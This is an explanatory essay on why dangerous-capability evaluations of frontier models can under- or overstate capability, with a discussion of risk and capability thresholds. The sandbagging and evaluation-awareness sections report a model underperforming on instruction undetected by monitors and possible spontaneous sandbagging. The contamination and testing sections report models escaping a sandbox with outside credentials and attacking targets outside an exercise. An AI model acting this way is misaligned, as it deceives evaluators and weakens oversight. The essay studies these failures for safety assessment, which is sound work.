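The correction changes the verdict only on the test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through lab work. That test has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. OpenAI's rule treats all 16 refusals as questions Astra could have answered correctly, which gives the highest score consistent with the results. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. On OpenAI's figures, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold.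 SecureBio's method assumes that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the rest, but the refused questions may well be harder.

Instead of guessing how much refusals lower a score, evaluators can test a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse. OpenAI ran a helpful-only version of Astra on its tests for Critical capability in biology, which ask a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments. On one test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the standard version 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On another, they scored 0.45 and 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore don't seem to have kept Astra below Critical. But the different training of a helpful-only version may have made it slightly worse at the task, so it is safest to run both versions and keep the higher score, as OpenAI did on the first of these tests.

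### Tools and prompts

GPT-4 Turbo is the best-known example of a model held back by weak tools. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws, it exploited 5 percent of the memory errors of one common type. Google's Project Naptime then gave the model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several, as Barnett and Thiergart recount. A developer that had relied on the first figure to rule out the capability would have missed nearly all of it.

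They also suggested, with much uncertainty, that newer models might depend less on scaffolding because developers would train them to use tools. OpenAI's tests of Astra fit that prediction. Its experts gave the model a goal, source code, common debugging tools and the company's standard agent software, and Astra found and exploited an unknown flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The experts weren't allowed to offer ideas, because the test measured what the model could do alone. The result is therefore a lower bound on what Astra and a skilled hacker could do together.

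People also disagree about how much help a tester should give. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and judged it weaker than its larger model Mythos 5 in some biology work, partly because Opus 5 wasted time checking its own results and did more than the task required. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that explanation in *Claude Opus 5*, published in his newsletter thezvi. He argues that no sensible user would let the model idle for eight hours of a $10,000, 24-hour study without stepping in. This is a good objection if the attacker is an expert, but a weaker one for a novice, who might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

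### Time and tokens

Evaluators have to stop a run at some point, and a model that was about to succeed then gets the same zero as one that was nowhere near. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Astra would have failed under a 24-hour limit, and under a 30-hour limit it would have succeeded only against the less protected version.

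The time limit also affects comparisons between models. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Opus 5 did well with a two-hour budget but fell behind Mythos 5 with six hours, according to thezvi. An evaluator who stopped at two hours could have concluded that the two models were about equally dangerous. This is a serious problem for relative assessments, in which a developer clears a new model because it does no better than an older one. If the new model is better only on long runs, a short test will miss the improvement.

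Tokens are often a better measure of effort than hours, because a model's speed depends on the hardware. For ExploitGym, OpenAI limits tokens but not time, and reports the success rate at each number of tokens spent. If the rate is still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably raise the score. If it has levelled off, more tokens alone are unlikely to help, though better tools might.

Models also need very different numbers of tokens for the same work. On a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), GPT-6.2 Astra solved 99.2 percent of challenges within four attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7 percent and used about four times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore favours the more efficient model. To estimate risk, evaluators should choose a budget that an attacker could afford, which can be large. Astra's runs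 on AISI's Zero Energy network were cheap enough that a criminal group could easily pay for runs ten times as long.

### Later training

A score describes the model on the day of the test. Anyone who later gets the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them, can train the model further. A low score is least reassuring if the model lacks a skill only because the developer chose not to teach it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports one such choice. When Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI research, such as optimising low-level code for AI chips. Performance in those areas stayed roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5, while Anthropic says that related abilities such as agentic coding were unaffected.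 The low scores are accurate for the model that customers use, but they don't show how much further training a thief would need to produce the gains that Anthropic held back.

A model may gain a dangerous capability without further training, because models can learn from material in the prompt, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. A model that has most of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the missing one from a manual that an attacker pastes in, and a test without that manual would not detect this.

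### Faulty tests

Some failures are caused by faults in the test. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, one of its tests for AI self-improvement, partly because a review found that it included problems no one could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI also found a fault in the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in JavaScript engines. The grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model's attack had used, which capped the score any model could get. OpenAI had used that grader for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it added a second AI agent that reads the transcript and checks which flaw the attack used, and it reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

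The effect of such faults is easy to calculate. If a share f of the tasks rejects every correct answer, and the model solves a share p of the sound tasks, then

observed score = (1 − f) × p

Faulty tasks do the most harm when a model is strong enough to be dangerous, because strong models lose the most points. If 15 percent of tasks are faulty, a model that solves 10 percent of the sound ones scores 8.5 percent, an error that hardly matters. A model that solves 95 percent of the sound ones scores about 81 percent, which is 14 points too low. To reach a threshold of 80 percent, a model would have to solve 94 percent of the sound tasks. If more than 20 percent of the tasks were faulty, no model could reach that threshold.

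A suspiciously low score can be a sign of such a problem. In a protein test that OpenAI is retiring, the model sees five candidate molecules. Only one binds to the target, but the model isn't told how many do. Astra scored 0 percent and the older Sol 7.6 percent. Picking one candidate at random would score 20 percent on average, so these scores probably reflect how the models answered as well as what they know about proteins.

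### Sandbagging

Unlike the causes so far, which need no intent, sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It differs from evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Either can occur without the other, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best, or underperform on request whether or not the task is a test.

OpenAI tested whether its monitors would notice sandbagging by instructing Astra to deliberately underperform. Astra could do so without being caught, even by monitors built specifically to catch sandbagging. The result doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it does mean that when OpenAI's monitors find no sandbagging, this is only weak evidence that there was none.

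There is little evidence that recent models sandbag spontaneously. Anthropic examined 18 suspicious-looking transcripts from Opus 5 and found no true sandbagging, according to thezvi. In 16 of them, the model found a way to get more points from the grader but declined to use it because it considered this gaming the test, which made its score lower but more accurate.

The results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, are harder to interpret. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for High capability in biology. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements over the earlier model, but SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, suggests that the model detected that it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well. He considers this sandbagging,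 whether or not it was a conscious choice.

This is his own inference, and more ordinary explanations also fit the results. OpenAI had already said that two of its four tests for High capability might be saturated, and a saturated test can't show an improvement. The company also adjusted what GPT-6.2 Astra refuses in high-risk areas, and Sequitur Research used different tests. None of these explanations rules out sandbagging, and the disagreement between testers is a good reason to repeat the tests under different conditions.

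### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is much better documented. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it thought it was being tested, or refused to answer for that reason, about 13 percent of the time in one set of evaluations, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In June 2026, Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. But Opus 5, released a month later, voiced them less often, even though it was slightly better at telling tests from real use.

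In September 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra in six scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. In 41.1 percent of samples, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At Astra's highest level of effort, the rate was 50.6 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5.2's output included suspicions that it was being tested more often than that of any other recent Claude model, presumably including Opus 5.5, which was released in September.

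These rates depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI had Astra continue real coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with another model simulating the tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6 percent of cases. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original work, which several models had done. Readers therefore can't rank models from different developers by their published rates.

The rates also count only what a model writes down, and newer models can do more without writing. AISI found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the maths problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested inside Sonnet 4.5 by finding and suppressing internal activity linked to fake or suspicious content. Misbehaviour increased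 in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

OpenAI writes that if a model reasons about how it will be graded, the evaluation can be treated like one whose answers were in the training data. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was highly aware of being tested and the testing period was short. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2's suspicions of being tested make its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic says it also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside tests and research into the model's internal workings.

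These conclusions all concern how a model behaves, which is what alignment tests measure, and they don't show that awareness of being tested lowers capability scores. Some results suggest that it often doesn't. Mythos 5.2 voiced more suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model, yet it rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A model that held back whenever it suspected a test would be unlikely to set a record, though a record score doesn't prove full effort. AISI found that Astra often considered whether a cyber exercise was simulated and sometimes went on to attack targets outside the exercise, so the suspicion did not stop it from displaying the skill. AISI does not yet know how much the suspicion influenced what Astra did.

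Awareness of being tested may explain less than one would expect, even about a model's behaviour. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the reduction was 57 percent. If Astra had behaved better only because it recognised the tests, the difference should have shrunk.

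Awareness of being tested could also lower a capability score even if the model isn't trying to hide a skill. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, much of Astra's reasoning about the test concerned whether the task had been made impossible on purpose. A model that decides it has been may stop trying.

### What the checks can rule out

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to check whether a test has failed to draw out a skill that the model has. Evaluators train the model on examples of the task done well and see whether its score jumps. A large jump after a little training suggests that the model already had the skill, though the training may instead have taught it. Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only if people can supply the examples. People can do so for known types of software flaw, but not for an attack that no human has thought of.

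Positive controls don't exclude sandbagging, because the new model may hold back where the reference model did not.

Evaluators can also compare a score with the trend from weaker models, for example by using Epoch AI's formula. If a benchmark has difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model with a capability of 155 should score σ(0.2 × 5), or about 73 percent. Sandbagging is only one possible explanation for a score of 50 percent. Opus 5 did worse at some cyber tasks than its general ability would suggest, and thezvi attributes this partly to Anthropic's decision not to train it on those tasks. The comparison also misses under-elicitation that affects every model to the same degree, because the new model's score will still fit the trend.

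Developers also use trends to look ahead, testing for precursor skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart give two ways this can fail. The dangerous skill may follow the precursor so quickly that it appears between two rounds of testing, or a single advance, such as a better scaffold, may produce both at once.

Outside testers bring different tasks and methods, and sometimes get different answers, as Sequitur Research did. But they usually have less time and access than the developer. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on only two of them. On AISI's long simulated cyber runs, up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, although AISI intends to use such summaries to monitor its cyber evaluations. If an outside tester gets a higher score than the developer, that raises the lower bound on what the model can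 do, but a lower score may only mean that the tester had less time to find the right prompt.

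## Does a high score mean that the model could help cause real harm?

GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test was far above the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in biology. But the High threshold is about helping novices make a known biological threat. Even an accurate score measures how well Astra answers expert-written questions, which is a different ability.

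### Construct validity

Psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure traits such as extraversion, which they cannot observe directly. They then have to ask whether the answers reflect the trait or something else. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this idea to AI benchmarks. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score a good deal, so the score must reflect something besides arithmetic. Researchers still often report scores on maths problems as if they were mathematical ability.

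Kearns argues that many flawed benchmarks together can estimate an ability better than any one of them, because their errors tend to cancel out. Averaging reduces errors that differ from test to test, but not errors that the tests share. For example, the average score on ten sets of written virology questions may be very precise, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

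Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the main factor in the usual statistical models largely reflected the size of the AI model. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so if a new model's virology score rises along with all its other scores, the rise may show little about weapons in particular.

### From a virology question to a weapon

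Nobody can test this directly by giving novices a model and seeing whether they make a weapon, so evaluators use proxies, which are safer or simpler tasks that they expect to require some of the same abilities. An attacker has to complete several more steps to get from a correct answer to actual harm, and question sets cover only the first row of this table.

| Step | Covered by question sets? | Other evidence |
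|---|---|---|
| The model answers an expert's question correctly | Yes | |
| A novice asks the right question and notices a wrong answer | No | Uplift trials, red-teaming by non-experts |
| The novice obtains materials and a place to work | No | Planning tasks on a computer |
| The novice does the laboratory work by hand | No | Laboratory trials |
| The novice keeps going for weeks or months despite failures | No | Long laboratory trials, in part |
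| The result works as a weapon, and the novice manages to use it | No | Experts' opinions of written plans |

If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on, then

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a model raises one of these chances from 50 to 90 percent, and an attacker would complete all the other steps once in a thousand tries. The overall chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.09 percent. If the model instead raises the chance of completing a step at which nearly everyone fails from 1 to 20 percent, the overall chance rises twentyfold. A high score on the first row is alarming if attackers fail for lack of knowledge, and much less alarming if they fail in the laboratory.

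Some tests cover slightly more of the steps that lead to real harm. For its threshold on known weapons, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, on virology questions with images and on long tasks that involve planning how to acquire a virus. These tasks still take place entirely on a computer.

Anthropic's red-teaming of the same model shows why the second row matters. Testers found quantities that were off by a factor of ten or more, and doses that the model had guessed. The model also reassured users that practical obstacles wouldn't be a problem, then readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. An expert and a novice can therefore get very different amounts of help from the same model, and a question set doesn't show this difference because an expert has already written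 the questions.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Evaluators can measure several of the missing steps at once by putting novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial published by then. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

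All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

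Participants in the group with models could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. They used them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its primary endpoint, the result by which they would judge it. The endpoint was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

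The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues split the later four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

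After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three central tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

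### Why the trial leaves the question open

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the central tasks, too few for the result of 5.2 against 6.6 percent to prove that the models were useless. For the difference to be statistically significant, at least eight of the nine would have had to be in the group with models. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the success rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

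The pooled estimate doesn't prove that the models helped, either. Its interval includes effects ranging from making success a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers also designed this analysis after the trial, when they already knew where the planned one had fallen short. The interval's upper limit is probably the most useful result, because it shows that a fivefold or tenfold gain on a typical task is unlikely for these participants with these models.

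The trial left out steps that a real attacker could not skip. The organisers supplied the materials and the laboratory, and simplified some tasks, particularly DNA assembly. But the participants also faced limits that an attacker would not. They could not ask another person for help, work outside the sessions or continue after eight weeks. Nobody knows whether these differences cancel out.

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case for frontier models, and models have changed a great deal since the trial. The models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which held participants back at DNA assembly. A newer model that makes fewer such mistakes could help much more. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This is perhaps because it is easier to learn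 by watching someone how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile, and better text might not help with those skills.

Users may also get better at using the models. Forty percent of the group with models never uploaded an image to one, though people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. A trial with current models might or might not show a benefit. It would also need many more participants or easier tasks, because another trial with only nine successes would be just as hard to interpret.

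### Expert exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2

For newer models, developers rely heavily on experts' judgements. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams used the model to write reports on technical problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. thezvi quotes the main results:

| Measure | Result |
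|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Feasibility rating of the reports | No higher than 3 out of 10 for any report so far |

Sixteen hours is about two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model saved nearly 13 working days. But the last row suggests that even the best of these reports described something unlikely to work, so someone who read only the first two rows would overestimate how much the model helps experts.

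The results are consistent because time saved measures how fast a team can produce a report, while feasibility measures whether the plan in it would succeed. A model that cuts three weeks of work to two days helps an attacker little if the plan fails. The model may still be dangerous if the team has enough expertise to repair the plan, because they can start the repairs sooner. Neither measure shows how much expertise the repairs would take.

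The participants' own judgements are the weakest of the three measures, because people are bad at guessing how they would have done without a tool. In the laboratory trial, participants without language models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. The graders' figure of 15 days is also an estimate, and it may have risen from 8.4 partly because the reports became more ambitious and partly because the model improved.

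Anthropic described Mythos 5.2 as very capable at literature review and computational analysis but a poor judge of which ideas are new and which technical details matter. This is important because a model meets CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 could not replace those experts.

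An exercise with the earlier Mythos 5.1 tested more directly whether a model can make up for missing expertise. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists who had doctorates with specialists in using language models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. According to Anthropic, the expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from experts, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. With only five teams, however, one unusually good biologist could have produced the result.

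In red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. The experts considered the catastrophic scenarios they had developed with the model largely feasible, whereas no report in the later exercise got more than 3 out of 10. The two exercises used different scales and tasks, so their feasibility ratings can't be compared, and the lower scores aren't evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less capable.

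### Leaked answers, cheating and tidy tasks

A test can also overstate the very ability it is supposed to measure. Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test's questions or answers during training and recalls some of them. If it remembers the answers to a share c of the questions, and can solve a share p of the rest, then

observed score = c + (1 − c) × p

If 20 percent of the answers have leaked, a model that could solve 40 percent of the questions without the leak scores 52 percent, which is a false positive if the developer's threshold is 50 percent. A model that could solve 90 percent scores 92 percent, an error that hardly matters. Leaked answers therefore inflate weak models' scores the most, whereas strong models lose the most points to faulty tasks.

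One check for memorisation is to compare a model's results on published and unpublished material. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better at finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols than in published ones. Memorisation would tend to produce the opposite pattern, but this is only weak reassurance because the two tests may not be equally hard.

Contamination is a bigger worry for tests built from historical software flaws. The benchmark on which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered so many flaws consists entirely of published ones. New flaws are better evidence, since the model can't have read about them. According to Help Net Security, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm, which found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed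 flaws that Mythos found. Both statements come from organisations working with Anthropic, but they concern real software.

Cheating raises scores too if evaluators count it as success, and some models cheat more often than others. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Because escaping was usually the only solution, the rates in ordinary tests are presumably much lower. But if the same pattern holds there, undetected cheating inflated the older models' scores more than the newest one's. A developer that compared these scores would then underestimate how much the newest model had improved, which would contribute to a false negative.

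Even without cheating or contamination, a score can overstate what a model could do in practice if the test tasks are tidier than real ones. A benchmark task has a stated goal, and a program usually checks the result. In cyber tests, the evaluator often tells the model which flaw to attack and can restart the exercise after a mistake. An attacker on a real network may have to find the flaws first, and one mistake may alert the defenders.

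Research tasks have the same weakness. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 (Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards), but only for "verifiable tasks", ones whose results can be checked. It also repeated Anthropic's statement that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of academic work. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research at Anthropic, though it wasn't certain, according to the passages in thezvi. Much of a researcher's job is deciding which problems are worth a month of work, and benchmarks don't test this because their problems are already chosen.

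### What an easy test can rule out

The usual defence of proxies is that they are deliberately easier than the real task, so a fail can support a rule-out even though a pass proves little. The likelihood ratio that Kaur used for clean results can measure this difference. Suppose 95 percent of dangerous models and 40 percent of harmless ones pass an easy proxy. A fail then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, while a pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. From even odds, a fail lowers the probability of danger to about 8 percent, and a pass raises it to about 70 percent.

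This worked well while most models failed. As harmless models learn more biology, more of them pass. If 90 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 50 to 51 percent. A fail would still lower it to 33 percent, but hardly any model fails. The leading models now do better than experts on several biology benchmarks, so question sets can no longer provide evidence that these models are harmless. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached the company's threshold for known weapons, and applies the safeguards anyway.

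Evaluators can make the argument useful again by choosing a harder proxy that models still fail. The laboratory trial is one such proxy, though it was still easier than the real task because the organisers supplied the equipment and materials. Novices who can't complete the trial with a model's help are therefore unlikely to manage the full process. Only about 5 percent of novices with a model completed it in 2025, which is some evidence that those models would not have enabled most novices to carry out the full process in eight weeks. The result doesn't show what an attacker could do with more time, or whether anyone would succeed if a few thousand people tried.

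### STREAM, a reporting standard

Readers can judge a proxy only if the developer explains what it is a proxy for. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for this in 2025. STREAM, which stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", began with chemical and biological benchmarks. It asks developers to report:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and how
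- how they built and graded the test
- how they elicited the model's performance, and which version they tested
- the model's results, with their uncertainty
- how people or other models performed on the same test
- how the results led to the developer's conclusion about risk, and what results would have changed it

The standard covers only reporting, so a developer can comply fully and still use a test that measures the wrong thing. But readers would then be able to see that the test doesn't match the threat. If a developer had to name the threat and report the scores of novices as well as experts, it would be harder to present a virology quiz as a measure of help with weapons.

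Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 already does part of this. It lists which threshold each biological test is relevant to, prints the scales that experts used, plots their individual ratings, and explains that most participants used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. The last item on the list is harder to satisfy. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 in biology, but complains in thezvi that the numbers keep rising and Anthropic hasn't made clear which number would have triggered the threshold. For example, if Anthropic had said before the exercise that a feasibility rating of 5 out of 10 would count as a warning, readers would know how to interpret a rating of 3.

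## How are thresholds set, and what margin is left below them?

To set such a number in advance, a developer has to work back from a harm to a test score, using three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, such as the largest acceptable increase in the chance of a biological attack. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. An alert threshold is a test score set low enough that a model should reach it before it has that ability.

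### Limits on risk

Some industries set thresholds directly on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked whether AI developers should set similar limits.

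They see real advantages. A developer that has written down how much risk it will accept can't easily decide, after an awkward result, that the risk was acceptable all along. It can also compare very different dangers and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. But a limit on risk needs an estimate of risk, and for AI those estimates are highly unreliable. Suppose society would accept at most 20 extra deaths a year, on average, from biological attacks that a model makes possible. If 20 groups attempt an attack each year and a success would kill 10,000 people, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most

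20 / (20 × 10,000) = 1 in 10,000

If 2 groups try, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and if 200 try, it is 1 in 100,000. The limit therefore varies a hundredfold with the assumed number of groups, before anyone has tested the model. A developer that wants to release its model could also pick the assumptions that give the lowest estimate.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk to help set capability thresholds. A developer would choose a limit on risk (a risk threshold), map the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and find the ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. It would then rely mainly on that capability threshold, because evaluators can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues think the risk estimate should inform the capability threshold but not determine it, though they would give risk thresholds a bigger role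 if estimates improve. They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Two years later, Anthropic still described risk in words. Its August 2026 Risk Report breaks the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) into three factors:

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

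Anthropic rated the result "low". According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so readers can't check the rating against a number. For automated AI research, Anthropic wrote that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. OpenAI's two frameworks put figures only on the size of severe harm, but a risk threshold would also have to state the highest acceptable likelihood of that harm.

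### What the capability thresholds say

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, with OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | High: meaningfully helps people with basic relevant training to make known threats |
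| Novel weapons | CB-2: gives a well-resourced team what it would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists for | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without a person |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |

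The two thresholds for known weapons are close, though "significantly" and "meaningfully" take a lot of judgement to apply. The others differ more. On AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of speed, while OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold increase. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, for a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would.

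Anthropic has rewritten two of its thresholds since February. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic adopted the current wording in May, saying it better tracks the threat it is concerned about. The threshold now covers less severe weapons, since damage comparable to COVID-19 counts, but it requires the model to replace scarce experts, where significant help used to be enough. Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries in thezvi that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a weapon.

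The footnotes to the new version define its terms more exactly. A well-resourced team has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators instead compared each model with its predecessor, they could find a small improvement every time and never record that a threshold had been crossed.

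The threshold for AI research has changed more often. Under the February version, a model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the July version, AI's overall capabilities have to improve at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. Anthropic illustrates this with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

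Anthropic revised the text in July partly to settle how to treat a case where AI does a growing share of the research but the research also gets harder, so progress stays steady. Without AI, it would have slowed dramatically. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration and a steady trend may just continue. That makes sense if the danger is speed, but it is less reassuring if the worry is that people can't supervise research done by machines, since that could happen at a steady pace. Anthropic covers part of this worry with a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and admits that its AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

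The August Risk Report then described the doubling as a potential early warning. Anthropic most fears AI research that speeds itself up until effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. The capability threshold, 81-fold in Anthropic's example, therefore already leaves a margin below that growth. But nobody knows how long a developer would have between crossing the threshold and reaching that growth, because in this scenario each gain makes the next one come faster.

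### From a description to a score

Anthropic uses CoBench to turn its AI research threshold into a test score. CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent.

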